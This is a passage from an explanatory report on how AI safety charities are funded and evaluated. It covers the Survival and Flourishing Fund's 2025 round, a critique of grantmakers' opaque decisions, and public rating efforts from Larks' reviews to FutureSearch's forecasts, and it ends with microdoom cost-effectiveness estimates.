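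Most of the money went to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recommended organisations using their websites and recent work. Groups that clearly worked mainly on AI received about $28.2 million. Including all the money given to groups that did some AI work raises this to $30.6 million. The midpoint is $29.4 million, or 86 per cent of the total, while biosecurity received about 7 per cent. The classification is rough, but even the lower figure puts AI's share at 82 per cent.

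About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. If he pledges $300,000 at a rate of three to one, the charity has to raise $100,000 elsewhere to receive all of it. Charities that accepted this arrangement got a boost in the simulation. Matching should make them less dependent on him, but if some fail to raise their share, he will pay less than the round's total.

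The fund had expected the three Freedom Track recommenders to direct at most $4 million, but they directed $14 million, almost as much as the six on the Main Track. The three on the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million, about an eighth of the Freedom Track's total. Tallinn's curves for the recommenders probably explain much of this difference, so his choice of whom to trust mattered at least as much as anything in the applications.

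MIRI's 2025 grant shows how much one group of enthusiastic recommenders can increase an award. The Freedom Track gave MIRI $1,561,000 and the Main Track gave it $46,000. About $1.4 million of the total was a matching pledge. A simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves gave MIRI nothing. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, so conflict-of-interest rules may partly explain that track's low figure. In the 2024 round, MIRI received only $54,000 in total. Its work can't have become thirty times as valuable in a year, although it may have asked for more money.

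For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each. AI's share could therefore fall, although the new rounds are also open to projects that involve AI.

### A complaint from a charity that lost its funding

In June 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied the US Congress, published a long criticism of how AI safety funders make decisions. Coefficient, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures had all declined to fund his group, and it had run out of money and stopped work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $288,000 for it in 2024, but that wasn't enough to sustain it.

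The director had an obvious reason to be angry, but he also published the letters. In the most informative one, Coefficient praised the group's policy ideas and said the group's lobbying record was better than it had first thought. But Coefficient still doubted the group's political skills, and it set an especially high bar for lobbying organisations because donations to them receive less favourable tax treatment. The director objected that the letter contained no scores or benchmarks, didn't explain where the bar was, and didn't mention three of Coefficient's six published criteria.

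Longview wrote that the group was doing good work but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. Macroscopic said only that it had discussed the application with advisers and decided against it. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". The group's director wrote that if he had known in 2023 what funders expected for about $2 million, he might have refused the job or run the group differently.

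#### The census of staff

The director also examined the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the people who made AI safety grants at Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation before joining the field. One person had spent a decade raising money for mainstream charities, three had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff at mainstream nonprofits, and two had briefly held unrelated jobs at such charities. Everyone else had learned grantmaking inside effective altruism or had no earlier grantmaking experience.

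He also counted four people with academic-style research backgrounds for every political advocate on these teams. He thought this helped explain why they funded so much research when, in his view, the field needed people to turn existing ideas into law. He wanted the funders to hire ten experienced political advocates and ten experienced grantmakers from mainstream philanthropy.

Staff were short of time as well as experience. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had written that most of them were "very part-time" and did the work after long hours in other jobs. When the director emailed the fund's manager in 2025 to ask for a meeting, the message went to a spam folder. Another of its managers repeatedly offered to write down his objections to the group but never did.

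The census covers only people who work on AI, so it leaves out Carl Robichaud of Longview, who works on nuclear weapons and ran nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade. The director suggested that Longview's AI staff learn from him. Job histories also can't show whether somebody chooses well. A former foundation officer would know how to run a fair competition but might be unable to tell a useful AI safety proposal from a fashionable one. The census supports the narrower complaint that these teams had little contact with people who knew other ways of doing the job.

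#### Whether a scoring system would help

The director based his alternative on five years of running competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 American counties. Applicants knew the scoring rules in advance. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and everybody could see the final ranking. He would let AI funders overrule the scores, as long as they wrote down why.

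He thought they could easily afford it. By his estimate, Coefficient gives over $100 million a year for AI governance, and foundations typically spend 11 to 15 per cent of their grants on administration. Spending a twentieth of that on better procedures would provide

$100 million × 0.12 × 0.05 = $600,000 a year,

enough for at least two full-time staff.

The director sent a draft to the five funders, and several people corrected factual errors, though he said none of the corrections changed his main point. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria, which is plainly wrong, since the director cited several foundations that publish theirs. The manager argued more convincingly that the fund has no single set of criteria to publish because it deliberately employs people with different principles. But each manager could still publish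 their own, as the director suggested.

Another grantmaker worried that charities would try to earn points rather than do useful work. If a lobbying group earned points for every meeting in Congress, it might arrange hundreds of useless meetings with junior staff. The director proposed scoring the quality of the meetings too. This helps, but someone must judge which meetings are good, so the system again depends on expert opinion. Homelessness funders have an advantage because flats are valuable in themselves, whereas meetings matter only if they change what somebody does.

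A scoring system would therefore be more useful for exposing bad reasoning than for replacing judgement. If a funder gave a lobbying group 2 out of 5 for political skill, the group could ask what would earn a 4 and point to evidence the funder had missed. Neither supporters nor critics of formal scoring have shown whether it helps funders choose better AI safety charities. A funder could test this cheaply by having independent judges score a hundred old applications without knowing the outcomes, then comparing the scores with what the charities achieved. The comparison would be harder for applicants that were never funded, but even weak evidence would be better than guessing, as funders do now.

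### Attempts to open the process

Some funders have become more open since the director wrote. In 2026, Macroscopic, whose letter to him had given no reasons, worked with another funder on a $10 million call for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes what the funders want from applicants and what they won't pay for. The funders promise a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

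Lightcone Commons opens the S-process to a wider group of donors. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka invites anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year to join and says he expects about $20 million in grants in the first round. Donors get more access than the public. They can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money, and they can look at an evaluator's past recommendations, which should eventually help them learn whose judgement to trust.

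When several donors want to support the same charity on the platform, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving that round. If Ana gives $70,000 and Ben $30,000, she pays 70 per cent of a grant they both want. In the earlier example, Ana paid for most of the lab because she valued it more. This split is fairer, although Ben could still save money by pretending not to want the lab.

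The platform pays evaluators 2 per cent of the money that donors let them direct. An evaluator trusted with $2 million earns $40,000, which may attract people who couldn't afford to do the work unpaid. The payment also gives evaluators a reason to tell donors what they want to hear. Keeping good records should limit this, but only slowly, because the results of AI safety grants take a long time to appear.

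Even this more open system relies on a small circle of people. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the platform, helped develop the S-process software and received $1.3 million in the 2025 round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz calls the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea. He is well informed but not an outsider, since he has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, publishes his own lists of charities, and agreed to be an evaluator in the platform's first round.

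Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources in one database, so outsiders can see where much of the money went. It can show, for example, that a charity received $500,000 from a particular funder, but not which applicants the funder rejected or why.

### What a refusal says about a project

Muehlhauser says that people who try to read meaning into Coefficient's refusals usually guess wrong. Coefficient turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, often for reasons unrelated to quality. It may lack the staff or knowledge to assess a project, or have other priorities that quarter. A policy group outside the United States may do better with local funders, and a group that criticises AI companies may prefer money from someone without ties to them. A grant also doesn't mean that Coefficient endorses everything the recipient does.

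*ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) describes the same problem at a smaller programme, which funds many kinds of projects besides AI safety. The programme received 654 applications and funded 42. The organisers turned down some great ideas because they couldn't assess them deeply enough, had complicated conflicts of interest or didn't have enough money.

A rough calculation shows how little one refusal can mean. Suppose half of all applicants are good, and a funder accepts 20 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 applicants, it accepts 100 good projects and 25 poor ones, and refuses 400 good projects and 475 poor ones. The chance that a project is good is then

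100 ÷ 125 = 80 per cent if the funder accepted it,

400 ÷ 875 ≈ 46 per cent if the funder refused it.

The funder in this example is a fairly good judge, and its grants are strong evidence of quality. But a refusal lowers the chance that a project is good only from 50 to 46 per cent, because the funder also refuses most of the good projects. Refusals from several funders would be stronger evidence, especially if they decided independently. Anyone thinking of donating to the projects left unfunded therefore has to consider adverse selection.

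Muehlhauser's account doesn't cover every refusal. Coefficient told the Center for AI Policy that it doubted the group's political skills, which is a judgement about quality, even if money and tax rules also played a part. A donor would learn much more from that reason than from the refusal alone.

Muehlhauser's critics were more concerned about how a refusal affects a charity than about what it implies about the charity. In the discussion, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself a suitable funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He said that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work and that Coefficient had found few good projects to recommend to them. One commenter replied that founders would avoid any area Good Ventures disliked, because it supplied about 95 per cent of the money Coefficient influenced. Muehlhauser disputed the figure,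 particularly for his own team. By 2025, other donors supplied about a fifth of Coefficient's total. Even so, a charity that Good Ventures rules out loses access to the largest source of money in the field, however good its work is.

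## Attempts to rate AI safety charities in public

No public rating of AI safety charities has anything like GiveWell's standing. Since 2016, a few individuals and small groups have reviewed the charities' research, scored their donors, counted their viewers and forecast what a grant would change. The most thorough series of reviews ended in 2021, and most later attempts covered only part of the field. When Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, asked *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), the first person to reply said no.

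### The case for rating in the open

Donors can check the reasoning behind an open rating, whereas a donor who disagrees with a private grantmaker can only decide whether to keep trusting them. Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, argue that GiveWell was so useful partly because anyone could read its thinking from the start, open its spreadsheets and change the numbers. Suppose a spreadsheet values a policy group at twice a research lab, on the assumption that the group's bill has a 10 per cent chance of passing. A donor who knows Congress well and thinks the chance is 4 per cent can enter that figure, which lowers the group's value to 0.8 times the lab's.

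Open reviews would also let charities and researchers hear criticism that now circulates privately. The pseudonymous reviewer Larks wrote in 2021 that people he respected had argued persuasively that some work he admired was very bad, and that he had learned of their opinion only by chance. Researchers who don't know the right people could waste years on an approach that experts have privately dismissed. Open reviews would save effort too. Brooks (2026) writes in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that every new funder has to build the same picture of the field from scratch, while charities explain themselves to each funder separately.

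Public ratings would also make funders more accountable. Open Philanthropy funded Timaeus, a small research group, but Nottingham (2025), in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, could not find out why it had not funded several other groups with similar aims, or whether they had applied. If a respected evaluator had publicly rated one of those groups above Timaeus, Open Philanthropy would have had more reason to explain its choice.

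### Reviews by Larks, Sempere and GiveWiki

Larks reviewed the field every year from 2016 to 2021. He read the research each organisation had produced that year and compared it with the budget, much as a securities analyst judges a company. He also compared cash reserves with planned spending to see how urgently each organisation needed money. The reviews discussed individual papers, often with objections, so a reader could reject his opinion of one paper and still use the rest. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* says that summarising the research was already a heroic task, and that turning all this into advice for donors was much harder.

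The last review shows that a group can do good research and still be a poor choice for a donation. The Centre for the Governance of AI had about $3.5 million in cash, enough for two or three years, and wasn't actively asking for more. Oxford University had temporarily banned its Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising, and the institute could not share its finances. Larks found that many of the groups he thought did the best research were companies or already had enough money, and that others disclosed too little for him to judge.

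He gave his own donation that year to the Long-Term Future Fund, and wrote his decision in a simple cipher so that readers would reach their own first. He admitted that the fund's public disclosure had been weak, but considered what it had told him privately adequate, so after six years of public reviews he was still relying partly on private information. By then he also had many conflicts of interest, some of which he couldn't disclose, and he told readers to assume that he might be conflicted about every organisation.

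In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to move from reviews towards numerical estimates. He listed the questions one would have to answer to estimate each group's impact, then answered them tentatively. He mostly skipped the groups that Larks covered, so many of the groups he evaluated did not work mainly on AI.

The method worked best when a charity had published its own estimate. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, had a model that gave a 95 per cent chance that the next dollar did more good at the charity than in AI safety. Sempere put his own assumptions into the model and got about 50 per cent. He thought this was still fairly good for the charity, but it made him distrust the original figure.

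Other judgements depended much more on his taste. Sempere sorted the researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk into about 5 whose aims matched his own, 4 he was unsure about and 14 he considered unaligned or unproductive. Commenters called the result "almost unfairly subjective". He never produced figures that could rank the groups, because he still had to resolve the remaining uncertainties and convert every kind of impact into a common unit. He was unusually open about his own reliability, reporting two significant mistakes in an earlier review of 24 grants and significant errors in at least 3 of 10 cases in another.

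GiveWiki, a site that compiled donation records, rated projects by who supported them instead of judging them directly. In 2023 it collected records of donations from 220 donors to 88 projects, almost all of which worked at least partly on AI safety. It scored the donors by their track records, then scored each project by its support from the donors with the best records. The top three projects were FAR AI (which does technical research), the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center.

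Twenty-two projects had scores between 186 and 213, and GiveWiki said that the tenth was probably hardly worse than the first. Only 36 donors had supplied their own records, and most of the data came from public sources such as the grants of Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a small donor who followed the ranking would mostly have copied these funders. GiveWiki also had too little data to judge how much room for more funding each project had.

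### Mowshowitz's lists and Manifund's trial

Donors who want names of charities can use the lists that Zvi Mowshowitz published in 2024 and 2025. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) draws on what he learned as a recommender in two rounds of the S-process, and adds some groups that did not apply. He sorts charities by type of work and rates his confidence in each as high, medium or low. Even a low rating is praise, since most organisations would not come close to making the list. He names Lightcone Infrastructure as his top choice but otherwise gives no exact ranking.

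Separately from his confidence in each charity, he estimates how much money it could use: less than about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more. In 2025, for example, he had high confidence in the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, but said it needed no money at the time.

Donors can't learn much from a charity's absence from Mowshowitz's list, though. He silently omits charities he considers a poor use of extra money, but also those that asked to be left out and those he had no time to study. He discloses several conflicts of interest. His own nonprofit, Balsa Research, comes first on the list, followed by his blog, and he sits on the board of an organisation that used to house Lightcone.

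Mowshowitz objects to judging charities only by the effect of an additional dollar. If donors rescue only projects that are about to collapse, a charity gains by putting its best work at risk and spending its secure funding on something else. He recommends sometimes rewarding people for what they have already achieved. An evaluator that published only estimates of this marginal effect could encourage the behaviour he describes, because a prudent charity with good reserves would always look like a poor use of donations.

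In May 2025, Lydia Nottingham spent about 20 hours testing whether Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, could evaluate AI safety organisations the way GiveWell evaluates other charities. There were more than 50 organisations to consider, so she first separated "guarding" work, which checks whether an AI model is safe to develop or release, from "robustness" work, which makes the model itself safer. She chose robustness groups concerned with superintelligence, partly because their research is especially hard for outsiders to judge.

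She listed thirteen such groups. Only six were publicly seeking donations, and she was too unsure to rank them. She had spent only 20 hours in total, about an hour and a half per group, and expected that 100 hours would have led her to quite different conclusions. Her most practical proposal was for Manifund to collect verified but anonymous comments from experts, including one-click verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team".

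### Rating videos by the minute

Manifund's next attempt covered something easier to count. Marcus Abramovitch, a professional trader who makes grants through Manifund, worked with Austin Chen, its founder, on AI safety channels on YouTube and similar sites, where viewing figures are often public. They multiplied the minutes people watched by three weights and divided by the cost:

score = views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm* ÷ cost.

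*Qa* is the importance of the audience, with an average person counting as 1. *Qf* is how well the video conveys something important, compared with a typical video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. For example, if 100,000 people each watch a third of a ten-minute video, they watch about 333,000 minutes in total. If *Qa* is 4, *Qf* is 0.5 and *Qm* is 0.75, that becomes 500,000 adjusted minutes, so a video that cost $5,000 scores 100 adjusted minutes per dollar.

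Good channels scored about 150 to 300. The same study estimates that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of viewing, before any adjustment, if spent promoting existing videos on YouTube, and 10 minutes if spent paying people the world's average income to watch. This is some evidence that good videos are a cheap way to get attention, but the estimates don't measure how much that attention reduces the risk from AI.

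Trazzi was among the creators rated, a week after he had asked for public figures, and he replied within a day. His short videos had scored 18. He said that the study had undercounted their viewing minutes by a factor of about ten and put their cost at $24,000 when he had spent four weeks on the grant at $2,000 a week. With his figures, the score was 389. Abramovitch agreed to correct data errors but defended the cost. He counted unpaid time for everyone, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while, and he now thought Trazzi's cost should be $26,000. With Trazzi's viewing figures and Abramovitch's cost, the score would be

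389 × $8,000 ÷ $26,000 ≈ 120.

The weights mattered even more. Abramovitch gave the short videos a combined weight of about 0.1, partly because they were clips of other people's podcasts, while Trazzi thought 1.0 was fair. That change alone would raise the score from about 120 to 1,200. Open publication exposed a large factual error in a day, which is one of the best arguments for it. It could not settle the disagreement about quality, but readers could see how much the score depended on it and choose their own weights. Trazzi also complained that Abramovitch had refused to delay publication, even though Trazzi had privately warned him about missing data and offered to help if he waited. A charity treated this way may be slower to share its data next time.

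Manifund had a conflict of interest in judging videos. In Manifund's edition of the study, Chen wrote that some of its most popular projects were AI safety videos and that it might run a fellowship for people who make them. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* then advertised twenty places by saying that each dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. That figure is an average for existing channels and is not adjusted for quality, so it is weak evidence of what twenty newcomers would achieve.

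### What Charity Navigator's stars measure

Some AI safety charities appear on Charity Navigator, a large American site that scores charities from zero to four stars. The site combines 45 to 50 measures in four areas: finance and accountability, impact, leadership, and workplace culture. It takes the data from tax forms and the charities themselves. According to its *Accountability & Finance* page, the site checks, for example, whether a charity has independent board members and audited accounts, how much it spends on its programmes, and whether anyone has misused its assets.

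These checks are useful because they are meant to reveal problems like the theft from the Singularity Institute. But a charity can keep excellent accounts while doing useless research. Charity Navigator's *Alignment Research Center* profile lists seven checks, none of which concerns the Center's research. The Center passed five. It failed the other two because it reported no policy on keeping records and didn't report putting its tax form on its website. FAR AI, one of GiveWiki's top three, has no stars because Charity Navigator's *FAR AI, Inc* profile lacks the necessary public data. Groups based outside the United States are not eligible for a rating.

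Charity Navigator also scores impact, but so far has done so for few charities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *With 200,000 Nonprofits Rated, the New Charity Navigator Aims High, Falls Short* reports that only 549 of the more than 200,000 organisations rated at the time had scores in all four areas. Charity Navigator estimated cost-effectiveness only for certain kinds of programme. Its *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) announces that all rated charities will be able to submit an impact report, beginning with a pilot for 500.

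In the new reports, a charity chooses its outcomes, labels each figure as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement, and enters its budget to get a cost per outcome. Guesses earn much less credit. A programme that trains AI safety researchers could accurately report its cost per graduate, which would help a donor compare it with similar programmes but wouldn't show whether the graduates made AI safer. A theoretical research group might have only guesses, and would score worse even if its work mattered more.

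### FutureSearch's forecasts

In August 2026 FutureSearch published AI forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals seeking money at the end of July. The company sells the forecasting tool, so it had a commercial reason to make the exercise look useful, although it published the results and detailed reasoning for free.

For each proposal, the tool estimated the chance that outsiders would take up the project's new work in some specific, publicly recorded way by the end of 2028, rather than trying to measure impact directly. It made three estimates, one each for the donor giving nothing, part of the money requested or all of it. The estimate for no donation allowed for other donors funding the project instead.

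The comparison was meant to show each grant's counterfactual impact. A forecast for funded projects alone would be misleading, because donors usually fund projects they expect to succeed. Dividing a donation by the rise in probability gives a cost per percentage point:

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
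| AI Safety Camp | Recognised AI safety groups adopt two of the camp's outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians in G7 countries outside the US back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | About $32,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |

The points measure a different outcome for each of the three, so they don't show that the camp is the best or Tarbell the worst. ControlAI is a better buy than the camp if a donor values its outcome more than about 6.5 times as much as the camp's, and Tarbell is a better buy than the camp if a donor values its outcome more than 11.4 times as much. One donor might think that 250 parliamentarians signing a statement could change a law, while another might think that signing commits them to almost nothing. FutureSearch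 warned that its order did not show which proposals were most worthy.

The results also depend on the thresholds FutureSearch chose. Tarbell will probably get its two citations without the donor's help, so a grant can raise that probability only a little. Suppose official proceedings would cite a journalism group three times on average without a grant and four times with one, and that the citations arrive at random. The grant raises the chance of at least two citations from 80 to 91 per cent, a gain of 11 percentage points. It raises the chance of at least four from 35 to 57 per cent, a gain of 21 points. The grant adds one citation on average in both cases, but the cost per percentage point is about half as much with the higher threshold.

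The cost per point can also depend on the size of the gift. ControlAI's first $250,000 raises its chance by 15 points, at about $17,000 per point, while the remaining $750,000 adds 16 points, at about $47,000 per point. The camp's cost per point is the same for its first $20,000 as for the rest. Tarbell's cost per point could be anywhere from roughly $43,000 to $86,000 because of rounding alone, since the unrounded gain could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points.

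The tool read an average of 39 web pages per proposal and contacted none of the applicants. FutureSearch warned that the tool could give too little attention to red flags that barely affect the forecast. For example, a dishonest founder may be quite good at getting publicity. The exercise also left out projects that didn't fit the question, such as shared workspaces.

Unlike most of the other ratings, these forecasts have a date when people can start checking them. By 2029 it should be clear whether events the tool gave a 40 per cent chance happened about 40 per cent of the time. But each proposal will receive only one amount of funding, so nobody will see what would have happened with another. The differences between forecasts for different amounts, which matter most to a donor, will therefore be much harder to test than the forecasts themselves.

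### How the attempts compare

| Attempt | What it measured | How | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larks, 2016–2021 | Research produced for the budget | Reading the papers and accounts | In 2021, gave his own money to the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Sempere, 2021 | The main uncertainties about each group's impact | Short investigations | Separate verdicts, with no common scale |
| GiveWiki, 2023 | Support from donors with good records | Weighted donation data | 22 projects nearly level at the top |
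| Mowshowitz, 2024 and 2025 | Confidence and money needed | S-process applications and personal knowledge | Broad tiers, with Lightcone first |
| Nottingham, 2025 | Type of work and need for donations | About 20 hours of research | Six possible choices, unranked |
| Abramovitch and Chen, 2025 | Adjusted viewing minutes per dollar | Viewing data, costs and personal weights | Good channels get 150 to 300 |
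| Charity Navigator, current | Mostly finance and governance | Tax forms and charities' own reports | Zero to four stars, or no rating |
| FutureSearch, 2026 | Effect of a grant on outside uptake | AI forecasts | Gains of 3 to 31 percentage points |

Only FutureSearch quantified what an extra donation would change. Larks and Mowshowitz came closest among the others, because they considered whether a charity needed the money as well as whether its work was good. The table shows very few disagreements, but most of the attempts measured such different things that they could hardly contradict each other. A donor therefore can't treat a charity's appearance in several of them as repeated confirmation that its work is good.

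### Why no public evaluator has lasted

Larks explained why he stopped writing the reviews in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a discussion started by Eevee (2023). They had become a huge and somewhat painful job, and he couldn't tell how many people they helped. Readers rated them highly, but they also rated much easier posts highly. Larks learned only long afterwards that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had once mentioned the reviews. A later survey of the field, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, did not replace them, since directing donations was not its main purpose.

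Manifund's work has also stalled. Abramovitch intended to go on from videos to podcasts, books, training programmes and policy work. In April 2026 Chen said that Manifund had no more studies of this kind planned, though he would love other people to produce them.

Paying for an evaluator should not be the hardest part. Spending 100 hours a year on each of 50 charities would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs, which is a twentieth of the time that GiveWell's researchers spend. At $150,000 per job, the evaluator would cost $450,000 a year, about 0.3% of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving budgeted for technical AI safety research alone. In the 2023 discussion, Joel Becker said that a lack of interest from funders had blocked his own early attempt. But Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said he would love to fund such a project if he thought the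 people behind it would do it well.

Chen thinks few people have the skill to rate AI safety charities well, and Ozzie Gooen, another participant in the 2023 discussion, suspected that most of those who do would rather work for Open Philanthropy or directly in the field. That preference makes sense, because they can take a job directing millions of dollars, whereas they wouldn't know whether anyone would act on their public reviews.

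The reviews would also go out of date quickly. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, told Trazzi that a research approach can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and that an election can ruin the prospects of a group with ties to one party. GiveWell can use a health study that took eight years from start to publication, but an AI safety evaluator would have to keep repeating its work, which suits a permanent staff much better than a volunteer.

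A reviewer in a small field also has to criticise friends, colleagues and possible future employers. Larks said he was somewhat selfishly averse to conflict, and he mostly followed what he called a "non-aggression convention", although he thought it wasted other people's time. Mowshowitz leaves charities out without comment, which has a similar effect. When reviewers publish only praise, donors can't tell whether experts distrust an omitted charity or have never examined it.

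The large funders could supply much of the missing analysis, but they have little reason to. Chen points out that Open Philanthropy and Longview will get their money whether or not they publish, and that publishing would expose them to criticism. A Longview employee told Trazzi that the firm uses cost-effectiveness estimates, and offered its advice to people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. So some of this analysis exists, but ordinary donors don't see it.

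Demand has also been weak. In 2023 one commenter guessed that at least the best fifth of longtermist organisations would find funding anyway, so recommending them would change little. Zabel thought that too few small and medium-sized donors would respond to public estimates. Another commenter argued that people usually start evaluators to challenge how others give, and that effective altruists already dominated this field and so had no outside establishment to challenge. But the lack of an evaluator can itself keep donors away, and at least one person in the discussion said it was among their reasons for not giving to longtermist causes.

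The money expected from AI company employees makes the argument about demand much weaker, because many of them will be new donors with no grantmaker they already trust. Matt Brooks and his colleagues are building grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects, partly for these donors. Charities can describe their needs there, and reviewers can explain their choices. In June 2026 the team opened a $1 million round of small grants (Brooks, 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). Most of each application was public, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

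The platform still has the older problems. Two of the three official reviewers were Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, so it draws on the same small group of people. In April, Brooks had not decided how to handle negative comments, which could harm people but would also give donors a lot of information. One reader worried that reviewers would copy the first opinions they saw, and suggested collecting everyone's initial view in private. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding the reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. The round was also limited to grants of $5,000 to $50,000, so a donor could not use its results alone to decide whether to give $1,000 to Redwood Research or to MATS.

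## Whether the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work can be estimated

GiveWell can tell donors roughly what it costs to save a life with mosquito nets. Evaluators of AI safety charities disagree about whether anyone can produce a comparable figure for those charities. Some multiply their best guesses together and conclude that AI safety work saves lives far more cheaply than nets do. Others think the guesses are too unreliable to support any comparison, and prefer to judge a charity's staff and plans.

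### From a grant to a microdoom

Most models multiply estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, the share of that risk that safety work can remove, and the share of that work that one organisation does. The result is the organisation's reduction in risk, which modellers often count in microdooms. A microdoom is a reduction of one in a million in the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent.

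Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, safety work can remove a twentieth of it, and one research group does a five-hundredth of the useful work:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.00001, or 10 microdooms.

If the group spends $10 million, each microdoom costs $1 million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, averting one microdoom saves

8 billion ÷ 1 million = 8,000 lives in expectation,

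at a cost of $125 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life with mosquito nets at $5,500 in 2022–2024, so the research group looks 44 times better. But if the estimate of its achievement is a hundred times too high, the true cost is $12,500 a life, and nets are more than twice as good.

Overestimating each of the three inputs by a factor of 4.6 is enough to produce a hundredfold error. But an AI safety charity could spend up to $44 million per microdoom before bed nets became the better choice for a donor who cares only about people alive now.

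Donors who disagree about how many people will ever live can still use microdooms to compare AI charities, because the unit doesn't count future lives. But they have to agree on the period over which risk is measured, because preventing a catastrophe this decade reduces humanity's total risk by much less if similar dangers keep returning.

### What the published models give

Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), written years before it was published, estimates the cost-effectiveness of the AI safety field as a whole. He guesses that AI safety researchers have so far cut existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. He also guesses that there are 300 to 10,000 of them, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year and having worked for an average of three to seven years. From these guesses, he estimates a cost of $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom.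 For example, 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years would cost $1 billion. If they cut the risk by half a percentage point, or 5,000 microdooms, each microdoom would cost $200,000.

This is an average for everything the field has done, but a donor funds additional work. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* noted that 500 researchers are probably much more than half as likely to avert disaster as 1,000. If 500 people have a 7 per cent chance and 1,000 have a 10 per cent chance, the larger group averages 0.01 percentage points per person, but the second 500 added only 0.006 each.

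Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, estimated the value of further donations after the field had spent $3 billion. Their range is $16 to $12,000 per expected life saved in the present generation. They assumed logarithmic returns, which means the next dollar does half as much good once total spending has doubled. Under that assumption, the range would be $160 to $120,000 if new donors took the total to $30 billion.

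*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* gives a simpler calculation, which assumes that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would remove 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk. That is 1,000 microdooms for $3 billion, or $375 per life saved. The 1 per cent comes from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, and it was unclear whether the estimate meant 1 per cent of the risk or a full percentage point. The second reading would make the work ten times as cost-effective.

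Other published figures are funding bars, the most a funder should pay. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a researcher who posts as Linch favoured funding work at $1 million per microdoom and leaned against it at $10 million. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* uses a median bar equivalent to $4.6 million per microdoom.

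| Source | Cost per microdoom | Cost per present life | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | $18,000 to $12.5 million | $2 to $1,560 | Average for the field so far |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | About $200,000 to $125 million | $16 to $12,000 | Next dollar after $3 billion |
| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* | $3 million | $375 | $3 billion of extra spending |
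| Linch | $1 million to $10 million | $125 to $1,250 | Funding bar |
| *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* | $4.6 million | About $580 | Median funding bar |

Most of these figures favour AI safety over nets, but they are not independent. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* takes its funding bar from Linch, and Sempere mentions another modeller who worked backwards from the same numbers. Linch warned in 2022 that these numbers were off-the-cuff and worried that people would base too much on them.

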